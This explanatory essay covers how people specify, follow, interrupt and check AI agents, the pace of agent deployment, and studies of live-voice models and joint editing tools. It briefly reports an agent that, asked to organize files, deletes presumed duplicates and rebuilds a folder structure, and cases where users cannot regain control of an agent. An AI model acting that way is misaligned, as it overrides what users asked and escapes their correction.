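# Designing AI Collaborators Around People, and How Fast to Deploy Them

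## Human control and three kinds of pace

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with little or no instruction between the steps. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent will search files, run programs and edit documents for minutes, sometimes hours, before it returns a result. How people can direct and check this work is a question for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. It has also become a policy question, because some people argue that companies should introduce agents more slowly, until people can work well with them. Both discussions rely on the words "control" and "pace", and each word has several meanings.

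Definitions of "agent" differ slightly. *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses its own steps and tools as it goes, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), a review of 22 systems, uses a looser definition. It counts a system as agentic if it is publicly available and interactive, works in multiple steps, and calls tools or takes actions, which would include some of Anthropic's workflows. The distinction between agents and workflows matters to users because nobody can say beforehand how many steps an agent will take.

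### A report from a folder of files

Suppose a manager needs a quarterly report. She has a folder of forty files: sales spreadsheets, meeting notes, some photographed receipts and the previous quarter's report. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) announced an agent for office work that can draft a report from scattered notes, and her software is similar.

She first gives the agent access to the folder, and it can read and edit only what she has opened to it. She then types a request, perhaps a single sentence. The model draws up a plan and enters a loop. It calls a tool, for instance to open a spreadsheet, and uses the result to choose the next step. The run sometimes pauses for her because the agent lacks information or needs permission for a significant action. It ends when the model treats the task as complete or reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. She reads the draft and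 either accepts it or writes another message.

This is a turn-based session. In a strictly turn-based interface, the person finishes a message, the model finishes its reply, and neither takes in anything new meanwhile. This suits a chat in which replies take seconds, but here the reply includes every file the agent opened and every decision it made. Products have begun to relax this structure. Cowork shows progress during the run and lets users queue further requests, which Anthropic likens to leaving messages for a coworker. Thinking Machines Lab has built models that listen and speak continuously, without turns.

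### Four abilities that make up control

A person in control of such a run can say what she wants, follow the work, intervene in it, and judge the result.

Saying what she wants is harder than it looks, because a one-sentence request leaves open questions such as whether returned goods count against sales and whether the agent may rename files. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models filled such gaps on their own, and in which the difference between what users meant and what agents understood grew with the complexity of the task. In a similar example from Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, a user asks an agent to organize some files, and it deletes what it takes for duplicates and rebuilds the whole folder structure.

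To follow an agent's work, a user has to know what it is doing and why while it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, shows a to-do checklist that updates during the run. Anthropic acknowledges that the right level of detail is hard to find, because people can't tell whether the agent is on track if they see too little and are overwhelmed if they see too much. Pu and colleagues interviewed twelve people at a large technology company who use agents daily, and ten of them often watched the agent for errors. One caught it looking in the wrong folder and stopped the run. Another told the interviewers, "I don't know what it's doing." The position paper *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues on similar grounds that an agent that needs fewer messages from its user still needs to explain itself just as much.

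Intervening means stopping the agent, redirecting it or taking over. Claude Code by default reads files freely but needs the user's approval before it changes anything, and the user can halt it at any time. However, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases in which someone notices a problem and tries to stop or override the agent but fails to regain control. Even a successful stop may come too late, since halting an agent does not restore a spreadsheet it has already overwritten.

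Developers seem to care a good deal about this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed people who program with agents about what it would take for them to grant an agent more autonomy. Reliable work came up in 66% of the responses, but 59% mentioned at least one of three other properties: limits on what the agent may do (34%), a view of what it is doing (35%), or a way to undo its changes (19%). Limits and undo relate to people's ability to intervene in the work, and the view relates to their ability to follow it.

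The manager still has to judge the result by finding out whether the report is right. She can see at once whether it has headings and a chart, but to tell whether the total counts one region twice, she must know the figures or go back to the files. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve regular users of generative AI. Some described long sessions of prompting and approving in which they checked only whether the final product seemed to work. A user can be active throughout a session and still not exercise effective oversight, meaning oversight that finds and fixes the error.

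A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. The manager may specify the report down to the column headings but be unable to see the run. She may see the agent open the wrong year's folder but be unable to intervene because the interface accepts no messages until the reply is complete. Or she may have a stop button but not know when to press it, because the log lists several hundred file operations. One ability can sometimes make up for the lack of another. If she knows the sales figures well and the agent produces only a draft, she loses little by not having followed the run. But if the agent has also emailed the report to the board, she can't catch its mistakes before the board receives them.

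### Task tempo, workload tempo and deployment pace

Task tempo is the timing of exchanges between a person and an agent within one task, measured in seconds or minutes. It includes how long the manager waits for her draft and how often the agent interrupts her for permission. Pu and colleagues use the term "micro-wait" for a wait that is too long to watch and too short to start other work.

Workload tempo is the rate at which AI output reaches a person who must deal with it, over hours or days. One agent's report is no burden, but a department head whose twelve employees each run an agent may receive reports faster than she can read them, even if every run went smoothly. Programmers already describe something like this. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one practitioner reported that weekly code changes had grown from a few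 hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Another described a backlog because agents generated code faster than people could review it. These are individual accounts and don't give an average.

Deployment pace is the rate at which companies release new models and tools to users, or employers introduce them in workplaces, over weeks or months. It differs from development pace, the rate at which laboratories train more capable models, whether or not they release them. Deployment can advance separately from development, as it did with Anthropic's Cowork. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) covered the launch on January 12, when only Max plan subscribers with a Mac could use the product. Anthropic opened it to Pro subscribers on January 16, to team and enterprise customers on January 23, and to Windows users on February 10. The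 announcement mentions no new model, and Anthropic says the product is built on the same foundations as Claude Code. Within a month, a technology that programmers already had was available to many more people and for different work. Development can also advance without deployment, when a laboratory trains a stronger model and keeps it in-house.

Fixing a problem with one kind of pace may do nothing for the others, or make them worse. A faster model improves task tempo by shortening the manager's wait, but if she uses the saved time to order more reports, their readers have more to get through. Limiting the number of reports per day would protect those readers but wouldn't make the wait for each report any easier. Postponing the next version of the tool by six months would give employees longer to learn the present one, but it wouldn't change the waits or the number of reports.

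The pace of development is also separate from the pace of deployment. Companies could keep rolling out existing models to more workplaces during a pause in training, and if new releases were halted, a laboratory could continue training at the same speed. Someone can therefore favor slower deployment and have no opinion about training, or the reverse.

### Older ideas about waiting, supervising and acting

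Research on these questions is much older than language models. In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, Miller (1968), a behavioral scientist at IBM, based his argument about waiting on short-term memory. A person solving a problem holds the goal and intermediate results in mind, and after about two seconds becomes aware of waiting, which makes forgetting and error more likely. He argued that a standard delay of ten seconds does not permit the continuity of thought that sustained problem solving needs. He expected efficiency to drop suddenly at certain delays rather than fall steadily, so for some tasks a ten-second response might be no better than a five-minute one, because the person's attention would have gone elsewhere in both cases. Delays do less harm after a person feels they have completed a step, which Miller called a closure. He described his numbers as "best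 calculated guesses" and wanted them tested in real work.

Later usability writers settled on limits of about one second for keeping the user's flow of thought unbroken and about ten seconds for keeping attention on the exchange. The Nielsen Norman Group's wording, which UChicago Web Dev reproduces in its course notes, adds that during longer delays the computer should show an estimated finish time, especially if response times vary a lot. Agents regularly exceed both limits, and their users often get no usable estimate. One person Pu and colleagues interviewed said a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Sending off the request gives the manager only partial closure, in something like Miller's sense, and only partly frees her for other work, because the agent may stop at any moment and need an answer.

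*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits, is the classic text on supervising. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over is hard because skills decay without use and an operator needs time to learn the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn it. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has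 to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

Much of this carries over to the manager. But Bainbridge could assume a plant with target values and alarms, and a quarterly report has neither. Many of the operators she wrote about had also once done the job by hand, and she worried about later generations who would not have. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes someone in the position of those later generations, who had no formal training in software engineering and used a coding agent as the main developer of a healthcare platform she could not have built alone.

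The question of when software should act unasked belongs to Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. His test system at Microsoft, LookOut, read an incoming email, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or filled in a calendar entry. The choice between acting and doing nothing is a small calculation. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, compared with not acting, and *C* the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

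*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If an unwanted calendar window does a quarter as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act whenever *p* is above 0.2. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold rises to 0.9. Asking the user is usually less harmful than acting wrongly and less helpful than acting rightly, so it is typically the best choice for middle values of *p*.

In LookOut, the harm from a mistaken action, *C*, was small and easy to estimate. The program proposed one entry, which the user could edit before saving, and it withdrew if the user ignored the offer. An agent makes many such choices in a run, and later steps build on earlier ones. If it misreads a date column in the third file, the harm depends on everything it later computes from that column. Horvitz's inequality still holds, but neither the designer nor the user can easily estimate *C*.

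Twenty years later, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, condensed more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to Horvitz's principles. They had 49 design practitioners test the guidelines against 20 popular products. Under the guidelines, designers should, for example, make clear what a system can do and how often it errs, and make the system easy to dismiss or correct. Two guidelines, updating cautiously and notifying users about changes, concern the pace of deployment within a single product.

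That study covered products such as music recommenders, autocomplete and navigation apps, where users see each suggestion as it appears and can ignore bad ones. An early draft of the guidelines included telling the user when to take control. The team found few applications of it in the 13 products and features they inspected, so they merged it into a broader guideline about cases of doubt. People working with agents take control routinely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* attributes this change partly to background execution, which gives users fewer chances to see what is happening, and notes that failures become harder to reverse as agents act more independently.

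In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose 14 principles for agents, arranged in four stages much like those of 2019, and use them to evaluate nine systems. They also argue that developers should not evaluate or deploy agents based on autonomous task performance alone, because an agent's success depends partly on how it works with people.

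## Thinking Machines Lab's models for live conversation

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, is trying to keep people involved in an agent's work by changing the model itself at Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded in February 2025. Most other attempts add something around the model, such as a checklist or an approval button. *Interaction Models* (2026), the company's May announcement, describes what it calls an interaction model, which takes in sound, video and text continuously and can speak while it listens.

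Thinking Machines Lab argues that AI laboratories treat autonomous work as a model's most important ability, and so don't design models or interfaces for people who stay involved. In most real work, the company says, users can't state all their requirements at the start and need to clarify and correct as the work goes on, but they drop out "because the interface has no room for them". Murati took the same position at a Bloomberg conference in June, where, Observer reported, she said she wants AI systems that are "more like a tandem bike", not ones that only advance by themselves and leave civilization behind.

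The lack of room that Thinking Machines Lab describes is the turn-based interface, which it compares to settling a crucial disagreement by email. The company borrows three conditions for good communication from Clark and Brennan (1991): people can interact with the same things, each receives what the other produces without delay, and both can send and receive at once. Text chat doesn't meet the last two, and it meets the first only to the extent that the user uploads what she is looking at.

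The announcement supports this diagnosis mostly by argument, though one footnote quotes an Anthropic model card, the technical description that accompanies a model. Anthropic wrote that the model's benefits were "less clear" in live use at the keyboard, that some users found it too slow, and that long autonomous runs brought out its coding ability better. This fits the claim that developers have neglected live work, but also the opposite policy of letting agents run alone because they do better that way.

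### Knowledge that people acquire at work

Thinking Machines Lab's *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay from July 2026, argues that intelligence alone won't let an agent work out what its user wants without further help, because work depends on know-how that outsiders can't easily see and that changes with each day's results. A chef developing a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display both use this kind of knowledge. The company cites Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on tacit knowledge, which people have without being able to put it fully into words. It also cites Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) for the claim that central planning fails, however clever the planners are, because productive knowledge is local and fleeting. A laboratory that trains one model and then freezes it is in much the same position as the planners.

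The company grants exceptions, such as chess and mathematics. The strongest chess engines learned by playing against themselves, and AI models are solving long-standing problems in mathematics on their own. In both fields, people can state the goal exactly, the goal stays the same, and the rules hold everywhere, so there is no hidden knowledge to miss. A single job may combine this kind of work with work that depends on such knowledge. In the manager's quarterly report, adding up the spreadsheets is close to the chess case, but judging whether the board will want to see returned goods separately takes someone who knows the board.

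This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that they have to take part through live conversation. Organizations can also put local knowledge into a model by training it further on their own material, and Thinking Machines Lab sells a service for this called Tinker. Hayek's own account of how dispersed knowledge travels was about prices, which carry very little information. A buyer learns that tin has become more expensive and doesn't need to know why. Speech also can't convey knowledge that people can't put into words.

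The better argument for live exchange is that people often recognize mistakes they could not have warned against. The chef may be unable to write down how salty a sauce should be, but he can taste it and object. Someone reading drafts in an ordinary chat can also object, but only once per draft. Live exchange lets them object more often, and video lets them point at things.

### How the model listens while it speaks

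Earlier voice assistants relied on a turn detector, a small separate model that decides when the speaker has finished. The large language model started work only after that decision. Uberti and Malkani, two engineers at OpenAI, explain that the assistant cuts the user off if the detector ends the turn too soon and feels sluggish if it ends the turn too late. *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (Sweezy, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's older voice mode listened for silence, so a pause for thought could trigger a reply.

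Thinking Machines Lab has removed the detector. A language model works on a sequence of tokens, small units of text, sound or image, and extends the sequence with tokens of its own. In a turn-based chat the sequence runs

*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …

where each *x* is a complete message from the user and each *y* a complete reply. The interaction model also works on a single sequence, but here each *x* and each *y* covers only 200 milliseconds. The model takes in a fifth of a second of sound, video and text, produces a fifth of a second of output, takes in the next slice, and so on, about 300 times a minute. The company calls these slices micro-turns. A remark from the user can therefore affect the output about a fifth of a second later, plus computing time. In a strictly turn-based chat the same remark has to wait for the end of the reply.

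The model can output silence as well as speech. It has to infer from the conversation whether the speaker is thinking, correcting herself or inviting an answer, rather than replying after a fixed number of milliseconds of quiet. It can also speak unprompted when something happens on camera, or talk at the same time as the user, as in live translation. Systems that listen and speak at once are called "full-duplex".

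The company builds all this into the model because of Richard Sutton's (2019) "bitter lesson" that general methods overtake hand-made components as computing power grows. It expects that scaling up a model will make it more intelligent and a better collaborator. The published results cover only one model, TML-Interaction-Small, so they don't test that expectation.

Short slices also limit how much the model can do before it has to respond. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 12 billion of them for each token. According to *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), a summary in the newsletter The Batch, the company has larger versions that it can't yet run fast enough for conversation. The fast model therefore passes longer reasoning, web searches and other tool use to a second model in the background, whose architecture the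 company has not disclosed.

The fast model passes on the whole conversation, not just a single question. If the manager mentioned returned goods ten minutes earlier, the model includes that remark with her request for a chart. It keeps talking with her in the meantime and brings in the results when they fit. Other developers connect a ready-made voice model to a separate reasoning model without training them together. This is more flexible, because any voice model can work with any reasoning model, but programmers have to code the handovers that Thinking Machines Lab's two models learn in training.

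### One spoken correction

Suppose the manager talks to her software instead of typing. She asks for a chart of sales by region for the third quarter, pauses for two seconds to look at her calendar, and then says she meant the second quarter.

In a turn-based voice system, the detector may treat the pause as the end of her request and send the recording to the language model, which begins a reply about the third quarter. She corrects herself while that reply is playing, but the model does not receive the correction yet. A separate component detects her voice and stops the playback. The detector then waits for her to finish and sends the correction as a new message, which the model has to combine with a reply she only partly heard. A detector that waited through longer pauses would have avoided the false start, but it would also have delayed the reply to every request.

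The interaction model receives the pause as ten slices without speech. It can stay quiet, or it can misjudge and start talking, because even without a detector it still has to guess whether she has finished. It recovers differently from a system with a detector, because her correction arrives in the next slices while the model is still speaking, and the model can break off mid-sentence and continue with the second quarter.

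After an interruption, a model needs an accurate record of how much of its reply the user heard. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for full-duplex speech don't test for this directly. The background model may also have already started on the third-quarter chart. The Batch describes the two models as sharing the same context, so the correction may well reach the running job, but none of the reported results measures whether it does. For a manager with a forty-minute run under way, correcting the job matters more than correcting the spoken reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), published eight days after the model, lists live steering of agents during long tasks among the problems the lab wants outside researchers to work on.

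### The company's test results

The announcement compares TML-Interaction-Small with voice models from Google and OpenAI. All the figures below come from Thinking Machines Lab's own tables. In those tables, "FD-bench" seems to refer to the Full-Duplex-Bench series, since the version numbers and test scenarios match, rather than to an unrelated benchmark named FD-Bench.

| Test | What it measures | TML-Interaction-Small | Rival |
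|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1 | Delay between the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply | 0.40 s | 0.57 s (Gemini-3.1-flash-live, minimal reasoning) |
| FD-bench v1.5 | Average quality in handling interruptions, sounds such as "uh-huh", side conversations and background speech | 77.8 | 54.3 (Gemini-3.1-flash-live, minimal reasoning) |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Share of spoken dialogues, each with several turns, in which the model meets every criterion | 43.4% | 48.5% (GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning setting) |
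| BigBench Audio | Accuracy in reasoning about audio | 96.5% (with the background model) | 96.6% (GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini, high reasoning) |

The first result is good, but it is weak evidence about control. *TASTE2* (2026), which describes the test in detail, reports delays of over a second for its own two models, so 0.40 seconds is a real achievement. However, Gemini also stays well within one second, the usability limit for keeping a user's flow of thought, and GPT-Realtime-2 with minimal reasoning misses it only slightly, at 1.18 seconds. People in conversation may notice smaller differences than that. The test measures the wait for the first sound of a reply, but the manager is mostly waiting for a finished chart.

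FD-bench v1.5 is closer to the question of control because it tests how a model handles interruptions, and the company has a large lead on it. But the test uses prerecorded audio, so the speaker interrupts at the same point with the same words whatever the model does, and can't rephrase or give up. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) makes this objection to one-sided tests in general, arguing that they cover only half of a two-way exchange.

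On Audio MultiChallenge, the model scores below OpenAI's model set to its highest reasoning level. The Decoder points out that it scores above competitors' fast variants. The fast design seems to reduce the model's ability to follow instructions over a long dialogue, but not by much.

The announcement reports no user study of joint work, so it doesn't show that people finish a report sooner or with fewer errors when they talk to this model than when they type to an ordinary one. In its July essay, Thinking Machines Lab says that the usual measure of progress, the length of software tasks a model can complete alone, leaves out what people and machines can accomplish together. The company says a laboratory can't measure that on its own because every organization has to evaluate it against its own objectives. That may be true of the final judgment, but a laboratory could still give the same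 task to two groups of people, one with live conversation and one without, and count the errors.

### Faster exchange and control

Of the four abilities that make up control, live exchange probably helps most with saying what one wants. When the agent reaches the returned goods, the manager can answer a question about them in a few words. Intervening also becomes easier, at least within the conversation. How well she can follow the run depends on what the fast model relays about the background model's work. Live exchange helps little with judging the result, because a spoken summary won't reveal that the total counts one region twice, and she can't skim or reread speech as she could a log.

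These gains require more attention. Suppose a run takes forty minutes. In a turn-based session, the manager might spend three minutes on the request and ten reading the draft; if she talks with the agent throughout, she spends all forty. The extra time is worthwhile if her remarks prevent errors that would take longer to find afterwards, or that she would never find. But a person can hold only one conversation at a time, so an employee with four agents running in parallel would have to leave three unattended. Live exchange improves task tempo but doesn't reduce the amount of AI output people deal with in a day.

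A model that may speak at any moment also has to judge when an interruption is worthwhile. This is Horvitz's choice between acting and doing nothing. His program LookOut made it once per email, while an interaction model makes it about five times a second. If the model wrongly chose to speak one time in a hundred, it would interrupt about three times a minute. Live speech can also put pressure on the person. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* mentions interruption and silence as means of influence that text lacks. Someone who feels she must answer at once may agree to a proposal she would have questioned in writing.

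In its July essay, Thinking Machines Lab answers the objection about attention by saying that a machine should do by itself whatever it does reliably, and invite oversight and feedback when appropriate, as people in teams do. It would learn what someone is trying to achieve and, over time, earn the right to act on their behalf. The manager then wouldn't need to talk for forty minutes, because the agent would ask her only the two or three questions she needed to answer.

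This would save her attention, but her control would then depend on which questions the agent chooses to ask. If the agent misreads a date column and sees no sign of trouble, it has no reason to call her, and a faster channel wouldn't help. The company describes knowing when to ask as an unsolved technical challenge, and none of the four benchmarks in its tables tests it.

### Releases and outside tests since May

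In May, Thinking Machines Lab planned a limited research preview within months and a wider release later in 2026. The company does not seem to have released TML-Interaction-Small publicly since then. On November 10, the model list on its website still linked "Interaction" to the May announcement.

The company has released other models instead. The first, Inkling, came out on July 15 with open weights, so anyone can download and adapt it (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Inkling accepts text, images and audio but produces only text, according to NVIDIA (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the company has "previewed" the interaction model. Inkling 2 Small followed in November, without audio support. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the company trained it on hundreds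 of thousands of long coding tasks and says it is not fully optimized for conversation. Long coding tasks are the kind of autonomous work that, according to the company, other laboratories put first.

Meanwhile, larger companies have brought live conversation to the public. In May, Semafor warned that top laboratories could release a similar product. In July, OpenAI launched GPT-Live, a full-duplex voice model that delegates harder work to a background model, for free and paying ChatGPT users worldwide. Sweezy reports that over 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features by then.

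The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that in OpenAI's own comparison, people preferred GPT-Live to the old voice mode in 75.7% of cases. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 0.7% to 75.2%, mainly because GPT-Live could pass the questions to GPT-5.5. The preference figure reflects how pleasant or useful a conversation seemed, and neither figure measures whether people steer a long task better by voice. GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing, so users could not show it a spreadsheet they were discussing.

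Voice models have since begun to work more closely with agents. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* opened the model to other developers on September 10 and pointed to a demonstration in which it delegates actions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In November, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced real-time voice for the Muse assistant, which users can interrupt and which works while they talk. A smaller project, *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026), reports arriving at the idea of an interaction model independently. Its model has about 8 billion parameters so that others can run and reproduce it. The paper takes the coincidence as a sign that the time for such models has come, and it at least shows that the approach does not require a very large model.

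There do not seem to be any independent tests of TML-Interaction-Small yet, although the company offered $100,000 grants for research on interactivity, including independent evaluations. *DuplexLedger* (2026) examined whether other full-duplex models stop when a user interrupts and whether they later remember the latest version of what the user told them. The model that reacted best to interruptions, Lychee-FD, stopped within 0.8 seconds in 90% of cases, but it gave the latest information on only about 26% of the memory questions. The other three models with published memory scores did so on between 2% and 12%. They rarely repeated the outdated version either, so they seem mostly to have lost the information. These are open models, smaller than TML-Interaction-Small, which may do better. But a manager who hears her assistant stop and accept a correction would reasonably assume that it will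 remember the correction, and these models usually didn't.

Newer benchmarks have begun to separate the two. *DuplexAct* (2026) defines eight actions in spoken interaction and tests whether a model performs an action and whether it follows through. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* replaces the recorded speaker with a second full-duplex model that can react, and finds that a model's performance depends heavily on its partner and on the task. A score obtained with one fixed examiner may therefore not hold for a hesitant or impatient speaker. The partners in this benchmark are also models, so it does not test how people fare.

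## Two designs for working while an agent runs

A person who steers an agent by live conversation has to attend to it for the whole run. Two research prototypes from 2026 need less constant attention. Cleo, from March, is an agent that shares a canvas with a designer, who can edit the agent's unfinished work or work on something else. Sidecar, from October, is a second chat beside a running agent, where people can ask about the run and prepare their next request. Both let people do useful work on the task when they would otherwise be waiting.

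### Editing an agent's work as it appears

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) began with a simpler agent inside Figma, a design program where several people can work on one canvas. The designer selects something on the canvas, says aloud what she wants, and watches the agent build it. The agent has 38 operations, such as creating a frame or adding a shadow. Every change appears on the canvas immediately, beside a small figure that marks where the agent is working. A request takes up to ten rounds. In each round, the agent chooses operations, carries them out, and checks the canvas against its plan for anything still missing.

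Ten professional interface designers used this agent for two tasks, one section of a web page in 15 minutes and a whole page in 25, and then talked to the researchers for half an hour. All ten said they could anticipate the agent's next steps. Five noticed during a run that it had misunderstood the task, and four realized their own instructions had been unclear. One designer said she didn't need to read a paragraph of explanation because she could see the agent creating a button. Another saw the direction the agent was taking with the top of the page and looked for reference images for the next section.

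Watching also made most of them want to join in, by copying a half-finished element into their own design or correcting a detail by hand instead of describing it. They could follow the work well but had no safe way to intervene. The agent compared the whole canvas with its plan and kept no record of who had changed what, so it sometimes undid or misread a designer's edit. Designers who experienced this stopped editing during runs and saved their ideas for the interview. Six said that other agents had already made them reluctant to interrupt.

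### How Cleo interprets an edit

Cleo, the second version of this agent, tries to tell whether a change is a correction it should learn from or separate work it should leave alone. It first works out who made the change by comparing its list of operations and their results with the current design after each round. If it gave a card a width of 300 pixels and the card is now 360 pixels wide, the designer must have changed it. Cleo writes one summary of its own actions and another of the designer's. When she makes a new request, it runs a similar comparison to find anything she changed while it was idle.

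A language model then decides whether the edit should change the plan. Under its instructions, which Son and colleagues print in full, it keeps the plan unless the edit contradicts the plan's overall direction or the designer has said something new. Small corrections and style changes don't alter the plan. In the last step of the round, Cleo checks what remains. It has instructions to leave the designer's edits alone, to skip any part of the plan she has already completed, and, if she has copied something, to work only on the original.

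Suppose a designer asks for three product cards in a light style. The agent has drawn the first card and is starting on the second when she turns the first one dark blue. She may be highlighting the best-selling product, which is separate work that doesn't affect the other two cards. Or she may have decided the whole row should be dark, which is feedback.

The earlier agent might have turned the card white again in both cases, since the plan called for a light one. Cleo's own last operation on the card set a white background, so it recognizes the dark one as the designer's edit and leaves it alone. If Cleo reads the edit as separate work, it keeps the plan for a light style and adds two light cards beside her dark one in the next round. If it reads the edit as feedback, it changes the plan to a dark style and makes the other cards dark blue too. Cleo's instructions favor changing the plan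 here, because a dark card contradicts a plan for light ones. If the plan had said only "three product cards", Cleo would probably have treated the same edit as a change of style and kept the plan. The result therefore depends partly on how Cleo happened to word the plan, which the designer may never have read.

Keeping the plan is probably the better default. If Cleo wrongly keeps it, the user can recolor two cards herself, or call the agent by name and tell it what she meant. If Cleo wrongly changes it, one experiment with a color may spread across the page. Horvitz's calculation supports this default, because it requires more certainty to act on a guess when a mistake does more harm. Horvitz also allowed the program to ask the user, but Cleo's procedure for updating the plan has no such step. Son and colleagues recommend that future agents consider whether an edit is a local change or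 an example for similar elements, but they don't report how often Cleo interpreted edits correctly.

### What twelve designers did during 255 runs

Twelve designers then used Cleo for two tasks. They spent 30 minutes filling an empty section of a portfolio site so that it matched the rest, and 40 minutes designing a start-up's web page from scratch. The researchers cut the recordings into turns, each covering one request and the run that followed. After a day's break, the designers watched the clips and explained why they acted as they did. The table shows what they did while the agent worked. The shares total more than 100% because a turn often included several kinds of action.

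| What the designer did | Share of turns | When or why |
|---|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70% | She didn't yet know what the agent could do, or had nothing much more important to do |
| Left the agent alone and did other work | 69% | Her own work was clearly more important |
| Worked on the same material: edited it, copied from it, or did one of the agent's pending jobs | 34% | The unfinished work gave her an idea, she wanted to use a result early, the work had reached fine detail, the agent had misunderstood, or its quality had dropped |
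| Gave spoken directions or a new task | 27% | The agent had misunderstood, its quality had dropped, or she had thought of another job for it |
| Stopped the run | 7% | The same reasons as for spoken directions |

In 140 of the 255 turns, slightly more than half, the designer did not intervene at all, even though the agent was built for joint editing. In 54 of the 86 turns with joint work, the designer also left the agent alone for part of the run. Son and colleagues explain that people hand a job over while their own work is pressing and return to the agent as that work becomes less urgent. Two designers timed their work to finish when the agent's did so they could combine the results.

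Three of the reasons for joint work don't depend on the agent making mistakes. A more reliable agent would give designers less to correct, but its unfinished work could still give them ideas, and they might still want to use part of it early or refine a detail themselves. Greater speed could reduce the need for joint work more than greater reliability would. Son and colleagues acknowledge that people might simply review the completed output if the agent finished a whole request almost instantly.

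Designers preferred to adjust fine spacing by hand because describing it was harder, but they tended to speak to the agent when they had work of their own to continue. They stopped the agent when they didn't know how to help it.

The designers could see the agent's work and change it at any moment, but they sometimes saw a problem and did nothing. Those who didn't yet know what the agent could do with a certain kind of task often watched until the end without correcting it, to find out. Four designers let problems pass when they had work of their own and found correcting the agent burdensome.

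Nobody in the study did the same tasks with an ordinary turn-based agent, and the researchers did not compare design quality or completion time. The results therefore show how people use joint editing when they have it, but not whether it leads to better pages. A dozen experienced designers took part in a single working session, using an unfamiliar tool whose main novelty was letting them join in. An earlier version of the paper, with ten designers and 214 turns, reported joint work in 31.8% of turns. Adding two participants changed that share little, but a few weeks of ordinary use might change it more.

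### The cost of looking away

Joint editing works well on a canvas, where a person can move or copy an unfinished card. The manager has less to work with while her agent reads spreadsheets, and if the run lasts a minute or two, she can't do much else either. Pu and colleagues interviewed twelve daily users, including engineers, designers and researchers, and asked each to describe two or three of these recent micro-waits in detail. The waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes.

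Eleven of the twelve switched to another work task during waits, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Some were away longer than they intended. One said the worst case was opening Twitter. But staying with the agent didn't guarantee that people noticed much. The person who described opening Twitter often missed the moment a run finished, even while watching for it, and an interviewee without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

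Some people used the time to plan their next request, but they had nowhere to put their ideas. A message to the running agent might disturb its work. If they opened a second chat, they lost sight of the run, and the new chat had no information about the job. Some started another agent run just to collect the same information again.

Programmers describe the effects of interruption in similar terms. In *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), six developers talk about how easily they lose their mental picture of a task, and one says that interruptions "pull down the castle". One says interruptions are especially disruptive while a developer is still working out what a change involves. Another says they are not necessarily a problem once the way to the goal is clear. If this holds for office work, the manager loses little by leaving after she has decided how to treat returned goods, but more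 if she leaves while still deciding. Unfortunately, the first runs of a task often come before she has decided.

A running agent makes switching between tasks harder than usual. Someone who answers an email while the agent runs has to keep checking on it, because it may need her attention at any moment. Six of the sixteen people who later tested Sidecar said their side tasks were interrupted in this way, and one of them said, "your vigilance is everywhere."

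The effect of AI tools on switching over months of work is less clear. *Evolving with AI* (2026) examined logs of how often developers returned to their programming software from another window. The monthly average rose by about 6.4 returns each month among AI users and fell by about 7.6 among non-users. Yet when the researchers asked people whether AI tools had changed how often they switched context, roughly as many reported a decrease as an increase. People may not notice the extra switches, or may not count a quick look at another window as a change of context. The logs also don't show whether waiting for agents caused the increase, since AI users may differ from non-users in other ways.

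### A side chat that cannot touch the work

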